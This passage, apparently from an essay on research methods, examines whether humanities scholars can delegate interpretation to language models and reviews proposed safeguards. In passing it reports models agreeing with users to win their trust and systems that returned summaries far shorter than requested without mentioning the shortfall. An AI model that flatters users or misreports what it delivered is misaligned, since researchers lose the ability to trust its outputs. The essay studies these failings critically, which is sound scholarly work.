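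The Times Higher Education reply *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason* is less persuasive. Its author reports working with thousands of researchers who use AI reflexively, but has a commercial interest as the founder of an AI platform for qualitative research. Researchers can also be happy with a tool that weakens their reflection. Explaining the signatories' motives does not answer their argument about what reflexive analysis is.

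The environmental and labour objection applies to a historian who uses a model to debug a script as much as to one who uses it for interpretation. Its strength depends on how much energy the model uses and how its developer treats workers, not on how well the model interprets. Someone who finds the objection decisive has a reason to avoid the tools altogether, but it doesn't show whether interpretation in particular can be delegated.

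The signatories' argument about definition also does not cover the historian's original question, which was whether one circle criticised the theory more often than the other. That question is about people in the past, and a historian can get it wrong however carefully they have reflected on their own position.

### Was "self-command" a common phrase?

The critic Henry Oliver raises a question of this kind in *AI and the future of the humanities* (September 2026). He had read that the phrase "self-command" was not widely used in eighteenth-century moral writing outside the work of Adam Smith, and he was sceptical. He could read a lot of primary texts, look for scholarship based on them, or ask a language model. He spent about 45 minutes asking Claude and GPT-6 Astra, with follow-up questions about other thinkers and *Sense and Sensibility*, and came away a little depressed at how good they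 were.

People often defend the humanities by saying that readers want to know what other people think. Oliver partly agrees, but on this question, he writes, "I also just want to know the truth." He asks how long we would go on choosing to know less if machines could tell us more of the truth than human scholars could. He expects scholars to spend less time finding out what was said and more time on criticism.

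Oliver does not report checking the answers against the texts, so his 45 minutes are not evidence of how accurate the models were. His argument does not depend on such evidence, because he asks what would be wrong with using a model if its answers were right. It is hard to see any objection to using one to find the date of a letter or count how many times a phrase appears.

Oliver's question is only partly of that kind. Suppose a search finds "self-command" in 300 of 20,000 digitised works by authors other than Smith. Whether that makes it "widely used" depends on how often writers used the alternatives. Oliver also wants to know about the concept, which an author could discuss at length as "government of the passions" without using the term "self-command". Somebody has to decide whether the two phrases mean the same thing. The count also leaves out works that libraries have not digitised,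 and Oliver complains that the British Library has yet to digitise some major collections.

Oliver's challenge still holds despite these decisions, because some ways of making them are better than others, and a good model might make them well. A reader could want the best-supported answer about the concept as much as about the phrase, and not mind who found it. But they would then need to see how the model decided what counted, since a different decision could reverse the answer.

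It also matters who is asking. For Oliver this was a side question, and he points out that everyone has many such questions and little time for them. Hardwig would let him rely on a good source, and Hila would too, provided he considered how reliable it was. Someone writing the standard book on self-command is in a different position, because people with side questions will rely on that book. If Oliver is right that there will be less scholarship of this sort, fewer people will be able to tell whether the models' answers are any good. But models may also lead people to read more scholarship. Oliver mostly uses Claude to find things to read, and says he looks at more scholarly papers as a result.

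### Deciding case by case

Simons and colleagues mention the signatories' rejection but argue that interpretive researchers can use models productively if they decide case by case. They would base this decision mainly on what role an output will play and how well the model has been evaluated for that role. The answer can vary within a project because its parts have different roles. If software finds passages and a model then comments on them, researchers may use the passages as evidence but the comments only as ideas for what to think about next.

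This leads to different limits on scale. Once researchers have validated a model for a clearly defined task with checkable results, they can apply it to a much larger collection. But when a model proposes interpretations, Simons and colleagues think the work can go only as fast as people can examine them. A model could suggest 50 readings of the ingenious-theory letter in a minute, but the historian would still have to compare each with the rest of the correspondence. This would give the historian a wider range of readings to consider, but might not save any time.

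Simons and colleagues avoid the weakest step in the signatories' argument, because they do not assume that every use of a model displaces reflection. They also want scholars to define when to restrict or refuse the use of a model because basic conditions of research integrity cannot be met.

One difficulty with delegation is that the parts of a project are not always separable. Anyone can check a transcription against the scans, so the task seems well suited to a model. But a historian who copies out letters by hand may notice that one critic's tone softened soon after he asked a patron for a post, and may read his later praise differently. With accurate transcriptions from a model, the historian would still miss the months of slow reading that might have revealed that connection. The objection is not decisive, since historians have long used other people's transcriptions and can use the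 time they save for reading. Still, checking each delegated task separately can miss a loss to the project as a whole.

The approach is also incomplete for interpretations, because nobody can evaluate a model's readings of polite refusals without first deciding what would count for and against a reading. People therefore have to do some of the interpretation before they can delegate any.

### If models become more accurate

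Greater accuracy would remove the objections about fabricated quotations, missed irony and superficial themes. It would strengthen the argument from dependence, since the historian would have a better record to rely on. It would also make Oliver's challenge harder to resist, and more tasks would pass the test that Simons and colleagues set for using outputs as evidence. Objections to opacity and poor privacy might remain, because a company can offer a very accurate model that outsiders cannot inspect.

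If models' answers were nearly always right, Hila's worry about understanding would become more serious, because people would have less reason to work through problems themselves. Writing about law in *Knowledge Intermediaries*, Khan (2026) argues that attention to invented citations, which developers keep reducing, distracts from how lawyers and academics are replacing their own research and judgement with AI tools. How much is lost depends on whether enough people in each field keep doing that work themselves, which universities and journals can influence.

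Even with a perfect model, the signatories' argument about definition would still hold, within its limits. The model could not supply the former nurse's reflections on her own reading. It might supply something else worth having, and researchers would then need to say which of the two they were publishing.

For the ingenious-theory letter, it is not even clear what "more accurate" means. A better model might draw on more information about patronage, identify an echo of an earlier letter and give excellent reasons for reading the praise as a refusal. Those reasons could justifiably persuade the historian, as a colleague's would. But the historian would have to follow them and weigh them against the other reading, and so would not have outsourced the judgement.

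## Safeguards proposed for interpretive research

It is hard to keep weighing a model's reasons against other readings when there are 1,000 letters to interpret and a deadline, so researchers have proposed working rules. Most of the rules take time to follow, and hardly anyone has tested whether they prevent outsourcing. Simons and colleagues offer the most complete set, with four lessons about choosing, understanding and evaluating models and combining them with older methods.

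### Choosing a model

The first safeguard is to choose a model partly by what a critic will be able to inspect afterwards, which addresses the hidden choices in a pipeline. By this standard, a small full-context model on the historian's own computer is often better for a narrow task such as sorting passages into fixed categories.

A larger model is not always the better choice. Simons and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Periti and colleagues, in which BERT-type models detected changes in word meaning better than prompted generative models did, especially subtle changes over short periods. Newer generative models may have closed that gap. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025) makes the same argument about size and adds that openness "is not an easy fix". A historian can download an open model and keep the same version for years, but needs hardware to run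 it, and universities differ greatly in what they can provide.

A historian can also adapt a model by training it further on texts from the 1840s. Simons and colleagues found only a few case studies of this in their field and call the evidence limited. Training a model from scratch would cost too much for most projects.

The historian can test candidate models by running each on the same hand-labelled letters and comparing the errors for each circle. These should be different letters from the ones used to correct the final count. Otherwise the chosen model may look better than it is, because it happened to suit that sample.

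### What LLM literacy includes

The second lesson, LLM literacy, addresses trust in both fluent prose and tidy tables. In the technical part, the researcher asks which system produced an output, which sources and tools it had access to, and how its training, its prompt and any retrieved passages affected the result. In the interpretive part, the researcher asks which categories the model imposed, which ambiguities it removed and which other readings it left out. Simons and colleagues compare this second part to source criticism, the historian's habit of asking who wrote a document, when and for whom.

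If a table shows that 30 per cent of circle B's letters are critical, a literate reader would ask whether the model read whole letters or passages, whether it could answer "unclear", and how it handled quotations from opponents. Asking about the quotations would have revealed that the gap between the circles was false.

Simons and colleagues do not expect every researcher to become a specialist, and they did not test whether literacy reduces errors. Evidence on general instruction is discouraging. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of AI training, but planted errors still lowered their scores. Marinov cites an experiment by Hwang and Jeong (2025) in which warning people about invented information was not enough to stop them from accepting it.

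Neither study tested literacy as Simons and colleagues mean it, which involves asking questions about a particular output. If the historian knows that quotations cause false labels, they can look for quotations, whereas a general warning may only make them slightly more nervous as they read 1,000 labels.

### Test sets that keep the disagreement

Developers compare models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored questions. Most benchmarks assume fixed categories and a single right answer. Simons and colleagues cite Eriksson and colleagues (2025), who found that benchmarks push developers towards whatever is easiest to score. A model can therefore do well on benchmarks and still apply the wrong assumptions when interpreting a letter from 1843.

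The third lesson is that scholars should build their own datasets and tasks. They would record each text's date, genre, origin and editorial history, along with any disagreement among its annotators. Experts would read the model's failures as well as count them, and the scholars would state which kinds of material the results apply to.

Suppose five specialists label 100 letters. They agree on 80 and split three to two on the other 20, with "critical" in the majority each time. If the dataset keeps only the majority label, a model that always matches it scores 100 per cent. A model that matches the specialists on the 80 undisputed letters but answers "critical" only six times in ten on the rest would score about 92 per cent, although its answers better reflect the specialists' disagreement.

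Which model is better depends on the question. A historian who wants to know how most specialists would read the letters can use the majority label. One studying how courtesy concealed dissent would learn more from the second model, because that work requires knowing which letters people disagree about.

At 15 minutes a letter, the five specialists would spend 125 hours on this small dataset. Simons and colleagues therefore call for shared datasets and for partnerships with computer scientists. However, developers may later train models on the published letters, and those models would then do better on these letters than on unknown ones. Simons and colleagues offer these proposals as an agenda and did not build a shared dataset for the paper.

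### Proposals and evidence

The fourth lesson, that models should extend established methods without replacing them, rests on the distinction between exploratory and justificatory use. Simons and colleagues would judge an exploratory output, or proposal, by whether it broadens the inquiry without misleading the researcher. An output used as evidence must come from a clearly specified task, be checkable, and be traceable to sources that readers can inspect. Researchers must also have evaluated the system on that task and similar material. Simons and colleagues also recommend repeating the analysis under different conditions and comparing it with another method. They apply these standards to each component of a pipeline separately, so a search that selects passages needs validation even when a model's comments on those passages are only proposals.

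Using a model in this way can improve the older method. Simons and colleagues cite Liesegang and Gläser (2026), who studied how scholars classify the purpose of citations. Preparing the task for a model forces researchers to write down decisions they would otherwise leave implicit. But if the task rests on a doubtful assumption, the model can repeat the same error thousands of times.

The rule addresses trust in pipelines and the tendency of a first impression to turn into a finding, but it is less effective against anchoring. Even if the historian treats a theme as only a proposal, it can influence what they notice in the next 200 letters, as the experiments with suggested tags showed. Writing down their own reading before asking for the model's would reduce this risk.

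### The letters study, redesigned

Under the rule for proposals and evidence, the letters study might look like this:

| Step | Role of the output | What the historian does |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Proposal | Reads 40 letters and drafts categories, then asks the model for others |
| Transcription | Evidence | Compares 100 random letters with the scans |
| Selection of passages | Evidence | Reads a fresh random sample of 200 whole letters and counts the critical passages the software dropped |
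| Labels | Evidence | Labels those 200 letters before seeing the model's labels, then corrects the count statistically |
| Readings of single letters | Proposal | Compares each reading with the rest of the correspondence |
| Draft summary | Proposal | Links each sentence to numbered letters or deletes it |

Reading the first 40 letters takes 10 hours and labelling the 200 takes 50. Comparing 100 transcriptions with the scans, at five minutes each, takes about eight hours. If the historian also spends an hour on the background of each of the ten letters quoted in the article, the total is about 78 hours. That is less than a third of the 250 hours needed to read everything, but much more than the one day the original study took.

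The selection of passages is the step a historian would most easily forget to check. Suppose that 40 of the 200 letters are critical and the software dropped the critical passage from four of them. The estimated miss rate is 10 per cent, but with so few letters the true rate could be from about 3 to 24 per cent. If all four letters came from circle A, the software may be creating a difference between the circles. Current models can easily read a whole letter, so removing this step may be the best remedy.

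The safeguard in the last row of the table keeps impressions from gradually being treated as findings. The historian keeps the model's early comments in a separate file and moves a sentence from it into the article only with the numbers of the supporting letters beside it. For example, if the model wrote that circle B "grew impatient with the theory after 1845", the historian must first find the letters that show this.

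With 200 hand-labelled letters, the redesigned study can reliably detect only a large difference between the circles. It also cannot recover the letters the heir burned.

### Defining the concept before prompting

The redesigned study depends on a good definition of criticism. Piper makes a general case for defining concepts first in the post *Generative AI Doesn’t Replace Theory. It Makes Theory More Important Than Ever* (2026). Earlier software could count words, but researchers can now ask a model to find much more abstract things, such as courteous dissent. If the historian hasn't defined courteous dissent, the model will still answer, and its default meaning will determine the result.

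In a theory-first design, the historian writes down the concept, the unit of analysis and the reasons for both before writing a prompt. Suppose earlier work on patronage leads the historian to suspect that junior scientists disguised their objections as questions. The historian might define criticism as any remark that gives the recipient a reason to doubt the theory under discussion, whatever the remark's tone. The unit might have to be an exchange of letters, because whether a question is a disguised objection depends on what the patron had just written.

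The prompt then works like a measuring instrument, and it can measure the wrong thing. A model told to find "explicit objections" would miss the disguised ones, and a model told to identify "hostile" letters would also pick up rudeness about an unpaid debt.

Several prompts may fit the definition equally well. The historian could word three parts of the prompt in two ways each, which gives eight versions to run. If the gap between the circles ranges from 1 to 9 points across the eight, reporting only the 9 hides how much the finding depends on wording. If all eight results fall between 7 and 9 points, wording is less likely to explain the gap, although every version may still misclassify quotations as criticism.

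Running eight prompts takes little time, but thinking through the definition may take weeks. A strong theory can also lead a researcher to find what it predicts, and a model asked for veiled objections will probably find some. The historian could test for this by including letters from senior scientists who had no reason to hide their views. If the model finds just as many veiled objections in those letters, either it is reading too much into questions or the theory about patronage is wrong. Nobody appears to have tested whether researchers outsource less when they define their concepts first.

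### Short sprints and visible steps

Definitions can also drift during the work, especially when each answer from the model leads to another question. *AI Sprints* proposes limiting a project to intensive sessions of one to five days. Berry adapted the idea from book sprints, in which groups write a book together in a few days, and from data sprints, in which programmers and subject specialists analyse data side by side.

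Berry contrasts cognitive delegation, which is close to outsourcing, with "productive augmentation", in which the researcher keeps control of the questions, the framework and the claims while the model writes code or prepares tables. Berry reached this arrangement on a second attempt at the failed program, after noticing that the text-extraction code was faulty and suggesting a different approach. Google's Gemini then quickly wrote an interface that would have taken Berry a long time to write by hand.

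The time limit comes from what Berry calls "cognitive overhead", the work of managing the model. As the program grew, Gemini confused different versions of it and restored features that Berry had rejected. Berry had to number the versions and tell the model to make only the requested changes. Coding agents in 2026 can manage far larger projects, so the limit of a few days is probably out of date for software. It may still be useful for people, since a historian who has made 60 small decisions over three months may not remember the reasons for them.

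For the letters, the most useful part of the method is the "intermediate object", which the researcher can inspect between the source and the conclusion. The historian would ask for a table with each letter's number, the relevant passage, a proposed label and the best alternative label, instead of asking which circle was more hostile. They would then revise the prompt after studying the table. This exposes decisions that a single percentage would hide. Berry warns that such a table can itself look like a set of facts. It also omits any letters that critics decided not to send.

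Berry also recommends naming an analytical framework in the prompt, asking for several alternative schemes, asking the model to explain its criteria, and treating all its output as provisional. Asking for criteria is the least dependable of these. *Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (Stoyanov and Ilieva, 2026) points out that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. The historian can test the explanation against the labels. If sceptical questions were supposedly counted as criticism, letters containing them should be labelled as criticism.

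The time pressure of a sprint favours patterns that software can extract quickly. In a data sprint, people with different training also had to argue about what the data meant, which a researcher working alone with a model does not have to do. Berry therefore suggests combining AI sprints with ordinary collaboration. For studies based on interviews, researchers must also consider whether participants agreed to let a company's model process their words.

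The evidence for the method is Berry's own software project, with no comparison group.

### Checking a summary without AI

A summary may be accurate sentence by sentence and still give an idea more weight than its source did. *Thinking Through Signs* (de Souza, Barbosa and colleagues, 2026) proposes PEEL (Protocols for Epistemically Engaged Literacy in AI) to detect this. PEEL combines Anthropic's model Claude with Voyant Tools, a text-analysis program that always gives the same counts for the same text.

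The researcher first loads a text into Voyant. Claude uses the word counts to list the most significant terms and groups them by meaning using the lexical database WordNet. Claude then writes a condensed version and classifies its parts as "reformulations", which can each be traced to a single sentence in the source, or "compressions", which merge several sentences or leave material out. Compressions are riskier, so the researcher has to discuss and approve them, and Claude is instructed not to treat silence as approval. Claude then fills in a notebook with the settings for Voyant's charts, which the researcher can use to compare the source with the condensed version.

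de Souza and colleagues tried PEEL on three philosophical papers. They also gave the papers to two other AI systems with a plain request for a summary. All three systems had to reduce each paper to 25 per cent of its length. The two with plain requests produced summaries of about 12 per cent, and in one case 7.7 per cent, without mentioning the shortfall. Claude's versions were between 24.9 and 29.7 per cent.

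One paper, about trust in AI, contained 23 words beginning with "responsib" and 132 beginning with "trust", a ratio of 17 per cent. The ratio was 16 per cent in Claude's summary and 31 and 60 per cent in the other two. De Souza and colleagues argue that a reader of the 60 per cent summary would take responsibility to be the paper's organising idea. That goes too far, since even that summary mentioned trust more often. The counts are also small. A proportional summary at 12 per cent of the paper's length would contain about 16 "trust" words and 3 "responsib" words, so three more mentions of responsibility would double the ratio.

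The trial cannot show how much PEEL itself helped, because Claude was a different model from the other two and had long instructions. These included keeping the source's wording in important passages, so vocabulary similar to the source's was to be expected. Even so, all three systems reversed the relative frequency of words about reliability. De Souza and colleagues call PEEL a proof of concept and say it needs further study.

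Measuring an AI's output with something other than AI is sound and often easy. A word count could have identified the short summaries. If a model reports that circle B's members often called the theory "absurd", a search of the transcriptions might find the word in only three letters. However, a search will not find a polite refusal, so it protects against only some distortions.

PEEL also needs some changes before a historian uses it on letters. Claude writes the condensed text in the first person to preserve the author's voice, so a condensed letter could pass for the correspondent's own words if its labels were lost. De Souza and colleagues ran the word analysis before any of them had read the papers in full, and let the results guide their reading. That is reasonable when exploring a large archive, but a historian who wants an independent view of a letter should read it before seeing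 the results.

### Verifying each claim

An article can contain dozens of claims that need different checks. Stoyanov and Ilieva propose recording the status of each one separately. For a claim *g*, they use four quantities:

- *O(g)* describes who did the work, from 0 for people alone to 1 for language models alone.
- *V(g)* is 1 if researchers have completed the checks that the claim requires, and 0 if they have not.
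- *P(g)* is 1 if they present the claim as warranted, and 0 if they do not.
- *R(g)* is the set of identifiable people who take responsibility for presenting it.

Their central rule is:

P(g) = 1 ⇒ V(g) = 1 and R(g) ≠ ∅

Researchers may present a claim as warranted only if they have completed its checks and at least one person takes responsibility for it. This rule applies for every value of *O(g)*, so even a historian who read all the letters unaided has to meet it.

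Let *g* be the claim that circle B criticised the theory more often than circle A. In the original study, the historian signed the article, so *R(g)* contained one person. But nobody had checked the labels, so *V(g)* was 0 and the historian should not have presented the claim. Now suppose the historian labels 200 letters and the gap disappears. The checks are complete, so *V(g)* is 1, but the claim has failed. The historian might claim instead that the two circles were equally critical, but this new claim needs its own check because 200 letters are too few to rule out a modest difference.

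Stoyanov and Ilieva also want researchers to keep an "epistemic record". The model writes down the main steps of its reasoning as it works, and the researcher follows them in order and asks for more detail wherever a step seems weak. The record also includes which sources people inspected, what they corrected, and why they accepted or dropped a claim.

Doing this for every sentence would be impractical, so they scale the record to the importance of the task. In Marinov's more concrete guide, the researcher's own judgement is enough for language editing and suggestions about structure, while choices of terminology and interpretations of an argument call for a second assessment or a comparison with the scholarly literature. Quotations, numbers and bibliographic details always need checking against the original. Checking 40 quotations in an article at five minutes each would take a little over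 three hours.

The weak point of the notation is *V(g)*, which allows only yes or no and requires somebody to decide which checks a claim needs. Comparing the transcription with the scan may be enough for a date, but it is much less clear when a historian has finished checking that a compliment is a refusal. Stoyanov and Ilieva mention interpretive checks but do not say what they involve, so a historian could click through 1,000 labels in an afternoon and set *V(g)* to 1. Stoyanov and Ilieva report no data, but they suggest that future work might measure the quality of verification.

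The proposed account of responsibility requires more than a signature. The people in *R(g)*, who are responsible for the claim, should understand the main evidence and reasoning behind it and be ready to explain, defend or reconsider it. A historian who meets that standard has formed their own view of the claim, which is the step missing in epistemic outsourcing.

### What disagreement between models can show

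In *AI Does Not Judge*, Irace (2026) proposes "epistemic archaeology", in which the researcher treats each output as an artefact with layers of cultural and statistical history. Running a second model costs little. Irace suggests treating differences between the two models as clues to what they learned in training, rather than using the second as the check on the first that researchers may hope for.

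One model might file the worker's remark about never being able to book a dentist under "work-life balance" and another under "control of working time". A researcher following Irace would ask what kinds of writing had led each model to its heading. Comparing the models helps reveal the assumptions each brings to a reading, which are hard to notice with only one model.

Irace's paper is conceptual and gives no procedure for drawing such conclusions. Drawing them is difficult because companies often do not reveal what they trained a model on. According to Marinov, models may also disagree because they understood the task differently, used their knowledge differently, responded to something in the context or made a mistake.

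When two models code the same remark differently, a researcher could rule out some explanations by putting the question to each model ten times in different words. If one model chose "work-life balance" nine times and the other twice, the difference would be stable. It might still come from later training on people's preferences rather than from the original training texts. Whatever the cause, it would be useful to know that the remark supports more than one heading.

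In Marinov's protocol for using several models, the researcher first questions each one in a separate session, without revealing the other models' answers or the researcher's own opinion, because models tend to agree with their users. Marinov cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2025) with 1,604 participants, in which agreeable answers made people trust the model more and feel surer that they were right. After collecting the independent answers, the researcher may ask one model to criticise another's, but should not count the result as independent. The researcher adds another model only to settle a specific open question.

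Agreement between models is weak evidence that their labels are correct, because models can make the same mistakes. Suppose two models label 1,000 letters for a historian. Each mislabels 100, and they give the same wrong label to 80. The historian can read the 40 letters on which the models disagree in ten hours, but the 80 shared errors remain. To find any of these, the historian has to read some letters on which the models agree.

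In Marinov's example of shared errors, four models took the same test of 34 tasks in Bulgarian, in separate sessions. They made some of the same mistakes, particularly in phonetics, so an expert still had to check the answers. Using more models also gives the researcher more chances to stop at a convenient answer. Marinov has not tested whether the protocol improves accuracy, and proposes comparing it with one model, repeated sessions of one model, and several models used without a fixed procedure.

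### What to disclose and what to keep

Other scholars can examine these checks only if the researcher leaves a record. Simons and colleagues recommend reporting the tools, datasets, model versions, prompts and preparation of the texts wherever they matter to the result. They state at the end of their article that they used ChatGPT-4o to help improve its language and style. Such a statement is enough for help with prose, but if a model labelled the letters, readers also need the codebook, the labels and the results of the checks.

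Cohen (2026), in *Scholarship Will Soon Be Much Harder to Save*, doubts that a model's name and a transcript will be enough to reconstruct how scholars reached their conclusions. In Cohen's experience, Claude selects different articles when given identical searches. Libraries may be unable to preserve very large models that companies keep changing and do not let anyone download. A research system may also run several agents in parallel for hours, leaving a record few people could follow.

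Cohen describes Claude Science, an Anthropic application for researchers that already saves each result with its code, the computing environment, a plain description and the conversation that led to it. Cohen would like libraries to store such records with the finished article or book, in text files that people could still read decades later.

For the letters, the historian can deposit the scans, the transcriptions, the codebook and a table giving each letter's number, label and supporting passage. These are the most useful materials to preserve, and also the simplest. A critic in 2076 may be unable to rerun the model, but could still open letter 412 and check whether the writer was quoting an opponent. Preparing the files might take a few days, and copyright or privacy may prevent researchers from publishing some sources.

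### Codes of conduct and journal rules

Researchers can easily abandon individual care when colleagues publish faster without it, so some scholars want common rules. Guest, Suarez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Against the Uncritical Adoption of ‘AI’ Technologies in Academia* that AI companies and their rhetoric harm universities, and compare their influence to that of the tobacco and oil industries in the past. According to Simons and colleagues' summary, the paper proposes that universities judge the use of AI by existing codes of research integrity, such as the Dutch code, whose five principles are honesty, scrupulousness, transparency, independence and responsibility.

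For the letters, honesty and transparency would require the historian to disclose the model used. Scrupulousness would require validation suited to the task, which disclosure rules alone do not demand. Independence would require asking whether the company that sells the model has an interest in the result. That question matters little for a study of a historical quarrel among scientists, but a great deal for a study of how AI affects workers.

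The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences has been revising the Dutch code of conduct for researchers and opened a draft for public comment in September 2025, as Cursor reported in *New code of conduct for researchers*. Ad Valvas, which covers VU Amsterdam, reports that under the draft, researchers should use only technologies "whose functionality is known and scientifically validated", and notes that this is difficult with programs such as ChatGPT.

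Read strictly, that sentence could rule out most language models, since nobody can fully explain how they produce an answer. It could also forbid historians from asking a chatbot for ideas, even though a bad answer there would do little damage. If it applied only to outputs used as evidence, and validation meant testing the model on the task at hand, it would be close to the rule Simons and colleagues propose.

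Publishing rules focus on disclosure and authorship. Stoyanov and Ilieva summarise current guidance, including that of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the World Association of Medical Editors. Authors must disclose substantial use of AI and remain responsible for the content, and an AI system cannot be an author. Readers therefore know whom to hold responsible, but that person does not have to show any understanding of the work.

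STOC 2027, a conference in theoretical computer science, comes closer to that by requiring a video in which an author explains the work. A history journal could ask for a ten-minute video on why teasing counted as criticism in one circle and as friendliness in the other. A historian who had never looked at the labels would find this hard to explain, though a model could write a convincing script. Unscripted questions from someone who had read the letters would be a better test, but they would take up that reader's time.
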